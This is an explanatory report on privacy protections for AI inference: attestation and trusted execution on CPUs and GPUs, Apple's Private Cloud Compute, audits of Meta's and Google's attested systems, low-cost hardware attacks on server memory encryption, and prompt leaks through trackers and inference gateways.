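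The log is usually a hash tree, like those that could commit a provider to its training data. A researcher who saved the tree's root last month can ask for a short proof that today's tree still contains every old entry in its old place. If the provider has deleted or altered a release, it can't produce that proof. Mortensen (2025) stresses in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* that the log only establishes that a program is public. Somebody still has to examine the program and decide whether to trust it.

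### Including the AI chips

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and a TEE in the main processor doesn't protect text once it moves to a GPU. Nvidia added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

Before the main processor sends the letter to the GPU, the software in its TEE requests the GPU's own signed statement, which must show that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware and its protections turned on. Without this check, the operator could install a device that records everything it receives. The two chips then establish a session key, and the GPU accepts protected work only from the holder of that key. This prevents the operator's software from instructing the GPU to reveal the letter.

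The GPU doesn't check whether the software on the main processor can be trusted, so the phone still has to. The phone must also check that the two chips are working together, because a dishonest operator could forward a valid statement from a GPU in another building. One solution is to have the attested software check the GPU. The phone can then use the hash to confirm that the server is running software that won't use an unprotected GPU.

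CENSUS, a security firm, tried checking both the Intel processors and the Nvidia H100 GPUs in Google Cloud machines, using the chip makers' own verification services. These services make checking easier, but anyone who uses them has to trust the chip makers' verdicts as well as their hardware.

The slowdown from protection is fairly small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that protection reduced an H100's output by 4% to 8%, with smaller losses for longer inputs and larger batches of requests. A service that needed 1,000 GPUs without protection would need about 42 to 87 more with it. An earlier benchmark by Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found a slowdown below 7% for most typical requests and almost none for the largest models. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU. Large models spend much more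 of their time calculating inside the GPU, where protection adds little delay.

These figures are for Hopper. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell chips run nearly as fast with protection on as with it off, and that they encrypt the links between GPUs, which matters for models too large for one chip. When Nvidia announced in June 2026 that Apple would use Blackwell's protections, it gave no measured slowdown.

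Google has begun to protect its own AI chips, called TPUs, in a similar way. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 that the first confidential version uses AMD main processors. Google probably chose them because its audited security software runs only on the x86 design that AMD and Intel share.

### Apple's five requirements

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in June 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It originally ran only on Apple's own chips. Most TEEs protect one virtual machine on an otherwise ordinary server, but Apple locked down the whole server. Apple set five requirements for the design.

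The first, stateless computation, means that a server uses the letter only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards. The software deletes the data once it has sent the response. In case any data remains, the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, generates new random encryption keys for the server's data storage at every restart and doesn't save the old ones, so anything left there becomes unreadable. This would also help a mathematician worried about training, because the server couldn't keep a draft to add to a dataset.

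Apple also wanted enforceable guarantees, meaning technical limits that don't depend on staff following rules. Every program on a server must be on a list that Apple has signed for that machine, and nobody can change the list while the server is running. Load balancers, which distribute requests among the servers, don't have the decryption keys, so a careless engineer who logged their traffic would capture only encrypted data.

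The third requirement rules out privileged runtime access. Engineers can't log in to a server to fix an outage, because Apple left out remote login and debugging tools. Apple also left out general-purpose logging. Only measurements and log entries in formats that it has defined and reviewed in advance can leave the machine.

Non-targetability means that an attacker who breaks into a few servers can't use them to go after a chosen person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address from Apple. Mortensen identifies this company as Cloudflare. The phone must also prove that it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is, and for this Apple uses RSA blind signatures. Apple has a public key, made up of the numbers n and e, and a secret number d. The phone turns a random token into a number m, picks another random number r, and sends Apple

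m × rᵉ mod n

Apple raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r mod n. The phone divides by r and is left with mᵈ, Apple's signature on a token that Apple has never seen. When the phone later spends the token, Apple can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which gives m again, but it can't tell which phone asked for the signature. Mortensen compares this to buying coins at an arcade and spending them in a machine that has no record of who bought them.

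The phone then encrypts its request for only a small group of servers, which the load balancer chooses without information identifying the user. If there were 10,000 servers and each request was encrypted for 50 of them, an attacker who compromised one server would have a key to about 1 in 200 requests, from random people. To find a particular patient's letter, the attacker would need to break into much more of the system, which somebody would be more likely to notice. Apple also makes physical tampering harder by photographing server components at high resolution before sealing each machine, and an outside observer monitors the checks when machines arrive at the data centre.

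Apple meets the last requirement, verifiable transparency, through the attestation exchange. Apple adds a hash of every production release to a public log, and phones encrypt requests only for servers whose software matches an entry.

A recent revision of Apple's security guide adds two complications, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents. Servers can now check other servers' attestations on behalf of the phone, so the phone relies on the first server to choose safe partners. The guide also describes an AI agent that keeps "bounded cross-request state" over a conversation, so data is no longer always discarded after a single response, though this needn't leave a lasting record.

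### What researchers can inspect

Apple promises to publish the software image for each release within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. In October 2024 it released a research environment that runs the server software on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can use it to check the log, start a release, send requests to demonstration models and modify the software to see how it behaves. Apple also published source code for some important parts, including the code that checks attestations and the program that filters logs.

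Apple pays people who find weaknesses. The largest reward, $1 million, is for running any code remotely with any permissions. Accessing users' requests from outside the protected system can earn $250,000, and finding an accidental leak caused by a configuration mistake can earn $50,000.

Neither the research environment nor a user's device can show whether the physical servers are genuine, so Apple relies partly on an outside audit. The audit examines how Apple sets up, verifies and protects its servers. Apple updates the audit every quarter, and each update covers the preceding 12 months. Apple notes that the auditor gives no opinion on its AI services.

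The design also creates problems for the provider. Mortensen points out that engineers lose familiar tools for finding faults. A company that can't link requests to customers would also struggle to bill them by use and could track abuse only roughly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety systems compare a customer's requests over 30 days, which such a service could not easily do without weakening its customers' anonymity.

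### Moving into Google's data centres

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it would run some of its most demanding AI requests on Google Cloud. The models are Apple's, but they build on the technology behind Google's Gemini. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of hardware security, made up of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan chip. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026), Patil and Lagar-Cavilla explain that Titan protects the start-up process and the underlying machine, while the GPUs and Intel processors protect the letter during processing.

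| | PCC on Apple hardware | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |
| Who makes the security hardware | Apple | Intel, Nvidia and Google |
| Who runs the building | Apple | Google |

More companies can now make a mistake that exposes the letter. It is in plain text inside both the Intel processor and the Nvidia GPU, so a serious flaw in either could expose it. The change also means that the machines again belong to an operator, Google, that might want to know what is on them.

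Faking a server should be harder in the expanded version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute than in the original design, where a user had to trust Apple for the chips, the certificates and the software together. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that for any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors. A thief with only one vendor's signing key could not fake such a component. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to secretly add another. Google and Apple have made the software that manages these machines open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

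Apple said in June that it would add the full protections gradually during a summer preview, so a request sent in the first weeks may have had less protection than the finished design is meant to provide. Apple also promised researchers access to live servers in a research mode.

Some Apple features now ask for permission before sending data to Google Cloud. MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) reported that these include a tool for generating shapes in Apple's office apps, and that Google is not allowed to train on the data or keep it long-term. This seems to be a contractual rule rather than a technical limit. It is unclear whether all these features run under PCC, so users can't tell from the words "Google Cloud" in a pop-up which kind of protection applies.

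### What a valid attestation leaves open

A phone can complete every check correctly and still send the letter to a server with a security hole. As *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out, attestation in general verifies that the intended software is running, but that software may contain vulnerabilities or a backdoor.

Releases of Apple's PCC that contained a security flaw could still pass attestation, because they were exactly what Apple had published. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, states that an attacker in a privileged network position might have been able to leak sensitive information. Apple had fixed the flaw by May 2026, but the record lists every earlier release as affected. It showed no known exploitation. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), one of the company's researchers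 found the flaw with Apple's research environment and received $150,000.

The chip maker also has to be honest and careful. Red Hat, a software company, calls the manufacturer's root key a single point of failure, because anyone who obtains it can forge the whole chain of evidence. The manufacturer already holds the root key, so it could certify another key that it had generated on an ordinary computer, and the doctor's phone would accept that computer as a protected server. Mortensen adds that careless key generation could have a similar effect. There is no evidence that Apple has done either, but a remote user couldn't detect it from the signature. Physical attacks on the chips are a separate, documented danger.

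### Is it enough that someone else can read the code?

Few doctors could understand a server's operating system, but the usual argument for publishing it is that users don't have to read the code themselves, as long as outsiders can and nobody can run a secret release without being detected.

This works well against a provider that wants to spy on one person. Suppose Apple built a version of its server software that copied a particular doctor's letters. The doctor's phone wouldn't send data to a server running it unless the software's hash was in the public log, and Apple couldn't remove the hash later without leaving evidence. If Apple didn't publish the software, researchers would notice a log entry with no software to match it. At an ordinary provider, an employee could make the same change in an afternoon and reverse it the next day, leaving no trace that a customer could find.

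But the log has to be the same for everyone. A provider could try to show the doctor's phone a version that includes the spying release and show researchers a version without it. To catch this, independent parties have to save the log's roots and compare them with the roots that phones receive. Two different signed roots for the same point in the log's history would be strong evidence of cheating.

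Apple can take up to 90 days to publish a release, so the doctor may send a letter to software that no outsider has yet examined. If researchers discovered a spying function three months later, it would embarrass Apple, but the letter could already have been exposed. The reply therefore makes spying detectable, but prevents it only if the provider fears detection enough. A company that advertises privacy to hundreds of millions of customers probably does, but a small provider about to go out of business has less to lose.

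Reading the software is also hard. Apple publishes source code for only some components, so researchers have to work out what the rest does from its compiled form. Mortensen recommends reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source code and confirm that it produces the same hash as the software on the server. This makes review easier, but people still have to examine the code. Sentry's discovery shows that capable people do examine PCC, but also that a flaw can last through many public releases before anyone reports it.

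Apple also writes the software on the phone that performs the checks, so it could send the doctor an update that skips them. But such an update could just as easily copy the letter as the doctor types it, so anyone who writes confidential text on an iPhone already has to trust Apple not to send a malicious update. The problem is more serious for a chatbot in a web browser, because the provider can deliver different checking code each time someone opens the page. An app whose releases appear in their own public log would be safer.

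The hardest case is a backdoor that looks like an honest mistake. A provider could publish the code, log it properly and leave in a subtle flaw that only it knew how to use. Attestation would confirm that every server was running the flawed version. If a researcher found the flaw, the provider could fix it, pay the reward and call it a bug, and outsiders would find it very hard to prove otherwise.

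## How well have attested AI services stood up to review and attack?

Like Apple, Meta and Google run AI models on attested servers, and both have paid outside firms to review their systems. The reviewers found serious flaws in Meta's system, which Meta patched, and concluded that Google as a company could still access the data in its system. In 2025, academic researchers also showed that anyone who can open a server, including the company that owns it, can defeat the protection of Intel and AMD chips with equipment costing less than $1,000.

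### Who offers attested AI

In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing, which was meant to let WhatsApp users do things like get a summary of their messages without letting Meta read them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that using the system be optional. The original design kept messages only in temporary memory. Pogorelec's *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (2026) reported in September that Meta was extending the system to its glasses and would also use it to protect stored data.

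Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips for phone features, and Pixel owners can see in a network log when their phone has used it.

Confer is a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal. *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (Goodin 2026) reports that it runs entirely on open-source software and that users can check that the servers are running that software. It uses open-weight models, which anyone can download. Free users can send 20 messages a day and unlimited use costs $35 a month, according to TechCrunch's *Moxie Marlinspike has a privacy-conscious alternative to ChatGPT*.

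*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* listed several other small services in June 2026, including Tinfoil, Venice and NEAR AI Cloud. In *Tinfoil* (2026), the writer Robin Sloan described Tinfoil's product as "end-to-end encrypted inference, basically". The description is approximate because the server's chips still decrypt the text to process it. Larger companies had made less progress. Microsoft offered confidential inference on its Azure cloud only as a preview, and Anthropic, which worked on the subject with the security firm Pattern Labs in 2025, had published a design paper but had not released a service.

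The table compares the three services with the most public detail. The information is from April 2026 for Meta, November 2025 for Google and January 2026 for Confer.

| | Meta's Private Processing | Google's Private AI Compute | Confer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | A language model run by Meta | Gemini | Open-weight models |
| Public code | Meta logs its software releases, but outsiders can't fully reproduce them | Google publishes hashes of its programs and the source code of one key component | All of it |
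| Who checks the servers | The user's WhatsApp app | Google's own systems | The user |
| Outside reviews | Two, with 49 findings in total | One, with 11 findings | No detailed public review known |

As of early December 2026, none of the leading general chatbots or the standard APIs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is known to let users check its servers through attestation by default. The closest is probably Incognito Chat, a private mode for Meta's chatbot on WhatsApp, which *Meta Introduces Incognito Chat* (Mazi, 2026) described in June. It is separate from the ordinary chatbot, so people have to choose it.

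The companies have said little about why. OpenAI has put stronger encryption on its roadmap without giving a date. Google called its outside audit "a foundational step" and promised more ways for outsiders to check the system later. Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because protection reduces an Nvidia chip's output by only a few per cent. It is probably harder to give up monitoring for misuse over time, saved histories and the tools engineers use to repair a crashed server. A provider would also have to let outsiders inspect software it now keeps secret.

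### Two reviews of Meta's system

Meta hired two security firms, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, to review Private Processing before launch. NCC Group started in January 2025 and spent 115 person-days on the service, which summarises messages, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. NCC Group thought the privacy protection was strong but warned that the service depended heavily on other components and companies. For example, Cloudflare keeps the public log of Meta's software, and another network company, Fastly, runs the relay that hides users' internet addresses, as NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) explains. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits, though some may be duplicates.

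Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks on the review it published as *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). It found 28 issues and rated eight as high severity, four as medium, four as low and 12 as informational. Two of the medium-severity issues could have let Meta change its encryption keys to work out who had sent a request.

The high-severity flaws are more alarming because attestation would not have revealed them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four problems in detail:

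- The server loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the hash of its software. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to run code that copied every message, and the hash would have stayed the same.
- The hash also left out the tables that tell a virtual machine what hardware it has. The software that manages the virtual machines could have invented a device with access to protected memory.
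- WhatsApp accepted the server's own statement of which security updates it had installed. An outdated server with known weaknesses could have lied.
- The signed statement contained nothing new for each connection. Someone who broke into one server once could have reused its statement and keys indefinitely, on a fake server anywhere in the world.

Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly. To address the reused statements, for example, it made each one include a random number from the user's app. Meta chose not to fix the other eight issues, all rated low or informational, and gave its reasons in the published report.

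Trail of Bits concluded that these were mistakes in how Meta built the system, not weaknesses in the basic idea, and it expects other companies to make the same mistakes. Meta could afford two expert reviews and needed them to find eight serious problems. A small service that has never been reviewed this way may have similar flaws, and its users would see a valid attestation either way.

### Google's system checks itself

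*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises NCC Group's review of Google's system. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review between April and November 2025, including 15 on the public report. They looked at the overall design, the encryption, the relay that hides internet addresses, the log of software releases and the rules on access by administrators. They did not review the phone apps or the AMD-based platform that protects several of the servers.

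They rated three of their 11 findings as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium ones could have let an attacker overload the service. The third was that someone inside Google might be able to tell who had sent a request by comparing when it arrived with when a phone had asked for permission to connect. The reviewers considered this the most prominent privacy risk because a single insider could in principle do it with little chance of detection, though it would be technically difficult. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that Google thought the risk was low, because so many people use the service at once that matching requests to users is hard. Google was still working on fixes when the report came out.

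The reviews of Google's and Meta's systems covered different parts, so the counts of 11 findings for Google and 49 for Meta don't show that Google's system is safer. The counts also leave out the most important point in the Google report, which isn't listed as a finding.

In Google's design, the phone encrypts the request with a public key built into its software and doesn't check the server's attestation itself. A Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers with a permit from a second Google service, Borg Prime, which checks the attestation. The user therefore relies on two Google services to check Google's other servers.

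Anderson and colleagues think this gives users strong protection against a rogue administrator, because no one can change either service alone. But they write that outsiders could get users' data if Google, "as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google could make Borg Prime issue a permit to a server that sends copies elsewhere. They regard this as unavoidable, since Google also designs the AI chips that process the text. A company that makes its own chips could always build in a way to extract data.

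The reviewers also had to trust Google on much of this. To show that a crash didn't save users' data to a file, Google staff crashed three programs while sharing their screen. The reviewers relied on Google's statement that only those three programs handle raw user data, and they could only briefly look at more than 370 internal services that the programs were allowed to contact. At the time, nobody could check the running software unless Google gave them internal access. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and to offer rewards for finding flaws.

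### Cheap attacks on expensive chips

Other researchers attacked the chips that these services depend on. The table lists three physical attacks from 2025 and one software attack from 2026.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | The server's motherboard | Under €50 | Read protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap (2025) | The server's memory | Up to about $1,000 | Defeated Intel's SGX, an older kind of protection, including its attestation |
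| TEE.fail (2025) | The server's memory | Under $1,000 | Obtained Intel attestation keys, and other secret keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD |
| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the server's software | None | Read and changed memory protected by AMD, and forged attestations |

All three physical attacks use a small device placed between the processor and the memory. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham built the one for Battering RAM. KU Leuven says that maintenance staff or government surveillance programmes, for example, could get close enough to use it, and warns that the attack would leave no trace. Keysight (2025) notes that neither Battering RAM nor WireTap needs a software bug or an exotic laboratory.

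Specialists already knew that such attacks were possible but thought they were very expensive. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of $170,000 for the equipment. They carried out their attack for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* also considers the much lower cost the main news about WireTap.

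TEE.fail is the most important of the three for AI services. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek, but TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the newest servers use. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with all its security updates and could then sign any statement they liked. They also ran an unprotected language model service that passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting a statement from a GPU in a different computer.

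A major cause is the way these chips encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted result is the same, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeats and gradually work out secrets. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could cover only 512 megabytes. Intel switched to a simpler method on servers so that it could protect up to a terabyte, which large AI models need. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the method on existing chips with an update.

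Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside what they promise to prevent. They design these chips for data centres and expect whoever runs the building to keep attackers out. SecurityWeek thought the companies seemed unconcerned about Battering RAM for this reason. Their position is consistent, and reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud company's guards and mainly fears hackers, but it doesn't help someone who chose an attested service to avoid having to trust the company running it.

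Fabricked needs no physical access, so the chip makers' promise covers it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that a dishonest cloud company could use it to read and alter protected memory, and that it worked every time. Manufacturers can often fix flaws of this kind with new firmware, but the fix protects users only if their app refuses servers that haven't installed it. This is why WhatsApp's mistake in checking updates was serious.

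### Why one stolen key matters everywhere

Someone who taps a single server's memory can at first get only the data that passes through that server. An attestation key is much more useful to an attacker. A thief who has the key from one genuine chip can use it on an ordinary computer to sign a statement naming the right software, and a doctor's phone will then send the patient's letter to that computer. *πCreds* (2026) says that extracting a key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

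The key can come from any chip the app accepts, including one the provider doesn't own. Suppose the app accepts any up-to-date Intel chip running the right software. A key from a second-hand server in somebody's garage would then work as well as one from the provider's best-guarded building, so the app's security depends on the least protected chip it accepts.

An outsider who stole a key would still have to divert users' requests to a fake server, which can be difficult. The provider already decides where requests go, so it could extract one key, add unprotected machines to its network and have them all present forged statements.

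Using one stolen key on 1,000 servers might leave a clue. The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to the identity number of the chip it came from, so all the servers would look like the same chip. If users' apps passed these numbers to independent researchers, somebody might notice that one chip appeared to be handling the work of 1,000. The provider could avoid this by extracting a key from every server, but it would then have to tamper with 1,000 machines without anyone involved revealing it.

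### How much protection is left?

The provider usually owns or rents the building, buys the servers, and employs or hires the people who repair them, whose ordinary work includes opening servers to replace faulty memory. The people best placed to carry out a physical attack therefore work for the provider, which attestation was supposed to guard against. Chuang and colleagues also describe how the chips rely on the operator for physical security, even though many services use them so that people don't have to trust the operator.

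Even so, an attested service is much safer than an ordinary one against most people who might want to read a prompt. A hacker who steals an administrator's password can't copy text from memory, unless the system has a flaw like those Trail of Bits found. A curious employee can't look prompts up in a log, because the service doesn't keep one. To start keeping prompts, the provider has to either publish the new software, where researchers may see it, or tamper with hardware.

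This probably removes most of the risk that a stranger will read the patient's letter, since a thief at the data centre would get a more or less random share of requests.

The mathematician is in a worse position if the worry is that the company itself will learn from people's work, because a company that wants training material doesn't need any particular person's chats. If a service with 10,000 servers answers 100 million requests a day, one dishonest server would collect about 10,000 of them a day, or more than 3.6 million a year. The equipment to tamper with that server would cost less than a laptop. The main deterrents would be the same ones that discourage a company from ignoring its training switch, although tampering would be much harder to explain as a mistake.

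*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) contrasts the protection offered by trusted execution environments (TEEs) with end-to-end encrypted messaging, which gives people mathematical guarantees. With the right equipment, an AI provider could still open its own servers and find the conversation.

### Proving where a server is

Since the chip makers can't fix existing hardware, most proposed remedies are meant to show users that a server is in a safe place. Google now publishes a register of the Intel machines in its cloud. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, has tools that take the chip's identity number from the attestation and look it up in this register to show whether the server belongs to Google or is "potentially someone's basement".

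Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, compares several other methods:

| Method | How it ties a server to a place or owner | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD issues special keys to registered cloud companies | AMD chips and mainly cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner signs a certificate for each chip | Intel chips only |
| TEE Anchor | The owner signs a certificate for each chip | Users must trust the owner's physical security |
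| Data Center Execution Assurance | A second security chip or its software equivalent vouches for the server | Slower, and adds another component that can fail |
| Proof of Cloud | Members of an alliance verify machines and vote to add them to a shared list | Costly checks for every machine |

Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, works with chips from Intel, AMD and Arm and adds only about five milliseconds to a check. It would stop a thief from using the key of a second-hand server, because no trusted owner would have signed a certificate for that chip. An owner could also withdraw the certificate as soon as it found a problem, without waiting for the chip maker.

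But proof of location doesn't protect users from the server's owner. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can access the organisation's own machines. If Google runs both the AI service and the building, a certificate showing that the server belongs to Google also shows that Google could tamper with it.

Having different companies write the software and run the hardware would help more. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a paper on checking secret software, argues that a neutral company with no reason to cheat either side should run the hardware. It suggests cloud companies, whose data centres are tightly guarded and sometimes at undisclosed addresses. A dishonest AI provider would then need the cloud company's help to get physical access to the machines. The cloud company would have that access but would gain little from reading the prompts.

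Finding a neutral host may be difficult, because the biggest cloud companies also develop or sell AI. Apple, for example, uses Google Cloud, and Google is both Apple's partner and a company with its own AI business. Apple says it doesn't rely on the chips' protections alone. It requires evidence from two manufacturers and keeps the attested encryption keys in a separate virtual machine.

Outsiders could also inspect the machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance has proposed that members witness machines in person and attach radio tags that show signs of tampering. An inspection can establish that a server was clean that day, but a technician could alter it the following week, so the inspectors would need seals that they controlled and a record of every later repair. For a service with thousands of servers, this would mean keeping outsiders in the building permanently, which would be expensive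 but not technically difficult.

A more lasting solution would be a chip that encrypts the same data differently each time, as Intel's older design did, but does so fast enough for the large memories that AI needs. Chuang and colleagues call for more research on this, but Sakurai considers waiting for such a fix unrealistic in 2026.

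## What leaks even when the provider keeps its promise?

Training opt-outs, retention terms and attestation all concern what happens on the provider's servers. Text can also leak from the web page where the user types it, from companies that pass it on, or through an assistant that sends it to someone else. Even when data is encrypted, its size and timing can reveal something about the text.

### Trackers on the chat page

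Website owners commonly add scripts from other companies to count visitors, measure advertising or record how people use the site. These scripts, called trackers, run in the visitor's browser and can read what is on the page. On a chatbot's page, that can include the conversation.

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested the websites of 42 chatbots in May 2026. They created accounts, accepted cookies and sent a few fixed prompts, such as a request for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood. They then searched the browser's outgoing traffic for the prompt or the title the chatbot had given the conversation. For nine of the chatbots that leaked, they also used a modified browser that logs every action of every script. From the logs, they could see which script had read the text, where on the page the text was, and what the user had just done.

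| | General-purpose chatbots | Health, legal and education chatbots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Sent conversation titles to a tracker | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Sent whole prompts to a tracker | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Sent the user's email address and the title or prompt to the same company | 8 | 7 | 15 |

Most of the leaks came from page titles, which trackers routinely collect. On a shop's website, a title like "Men's running shoes" reveals little. Chatbots treat each conversation as a separate page and give it a title that summarises what the user asked, so trackers collect that summary. On all nine chatbots in the detailed test, trackers received the title when the user switched to an older conversation. Six leaked the title or the prompt as soon as the user submitted the prompt.

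Whole prompts leaked in other ways. You.com put the prompt in the page's web address, so every tracker that recorded the address received it. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, Microsoft's Clarity, a tracker that lets website owners replay a visitor's session, read the prompt directly from the text box.

For the mathematician, a title like "Forced blow-up for the Euler equations" reveals about as much as the rumour that led OpenAI to work on the problem. A title is less dangerous for the patient in the discharge letter, because the email address sent with it is the doctor's. People who ask about their own health or legal trouble don't have that protection, since the address is their own. The service AI Lawyer sent the title and the user's email address to Meta and ByteDance in the same request.

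A chatbot company can leak titles this way without breaking a promise not to train on them. The results are harder to reconcile with the privacy notices of several of the companies, which said they did not sell data or share it for targeted advertising. Bekos and colleagues think the companies added ordinary website tools without considering what those tools would collect on a chatbot's page.

The test covered only two weeks, and it doesn't show what the trackers' owners did with the data they received. ChatGPT and Grok were among the 21 services that leaked titles, but both have since removed the trackers. TheLawGPT fixed its settings after the researchers wrote to it, and six other services acknowledged the warning or passed it on to their staff. Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot were not among the 21.

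### Cookie choices and open links

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, covers fewer services but includes phone apps. The researchers tested the websites of nine well-known chatbots and the Android apps that eight of them offer, and found 44 outside organisations receiving data. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to other companies. The researchers reported the problems to the providers and to European data protection authorities.

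Some of the trackers loaded only after the user accepted non-essential cookies, so refusing them reduces the leak on some services. Because Bekos and colleagues accepted all cookies, their results may overstate the leak for people who refuse.

Sharing a conversation's web address with a tracker can expose the conversation if people other than its owner can open the link. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* describes an earlier study by the same institute, which found that Grok and Perplexity sent trackers the addresses of conversations that anyone with the link could sometimes open. According to LeakyLM, the study's project page, TikTok's tracker also received the exact text of messages from conversations that people had shared on Grok.

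The researchers had no evidence that any tracker company had opened the links. In *LeakyLM*, a critique of the study, ndurner argues that the study's presentation was too dramatic. For ChatGPT and Claude, the evidence showed that addresses, titles or topics, and identifiers were transmitted, but not that the conversations themselves were accessed. That seems right, although a title alone can give a rival the information it needs.

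Of the 20 chatbots in *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies. But Google and Meta run two of the largest tracking businesses themselves, so this result is less reassuring for Gemini and Meta AI.

People can stop most of these leaks with a browser extension that blocks trackers. But UC Davis' *Big Help or Big Brother?* reports that AI assistants built as browser extensions often also send sensitive information to trackers. Software that calls a model through an API doesn't load the chatbot's page, so a hospital program that writes letters this way avoids these leaks unless its developer has added trackers.

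### Companies between the user and the model

When a developer uses a gateway, a request may go through several companies before it reaches the model, and each of them can see the whole prompt.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security firm Dragos tested these routes. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and login details, including working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. These keys are canaries that detect whether someone has read a prompt, rather than whether a model was trained on it. If somebody tries to log in with a key that appeared in only one prompt, they must have seen that prompt or a copy of it.

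The team also mapped the routes its requests took. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own location. The researchers made some requests slightly faulty, and each company along the route added its own error message around the next company's. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, several hundred of which included a system it couldn't identify.

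Attackers were stealing prompts from three companies that host models, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, dates the earliest breach to mid-July. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent to the company during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys. They tried some of the keys within hours.

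Some of those keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attackers were probably copying requests at the host's front end. If so, zero data retention (ZDR) could not have helped, because the thieves had the text before the host could delete it. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag. The stolen keys alone don't show whether the thieves copied these requests in transit too or the hosts wrongly stored them.

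Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, where the cheapest seller gets the request, some sellers had switched on logging and were reading what came through. One person on a home internet connection in France tried to log in to Dragos's test servers with passwords from two prompts. A customer's contract with a gateway offers little protection against a seller like this, whom the customer may not know about.

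Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI developer opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". In one case, somebody posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. The developer, or someone it worked with, must have kept at least the link, but this doesn't prove that anyone kept the rest of the prompt.

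On 24 November, the Chinese developer MiniMax described a mechanism that could produce such results. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said its security software had extracted links from some requests, logged them and opened some automatically. It has turned this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the recorded links. It says it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached anyone else.

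Within days of the findings, the gateway OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and removed the ZDR label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for a particular model. Some of these removals were precautions. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It plans to run similar tests regularly and will require evidence before restoring the label.

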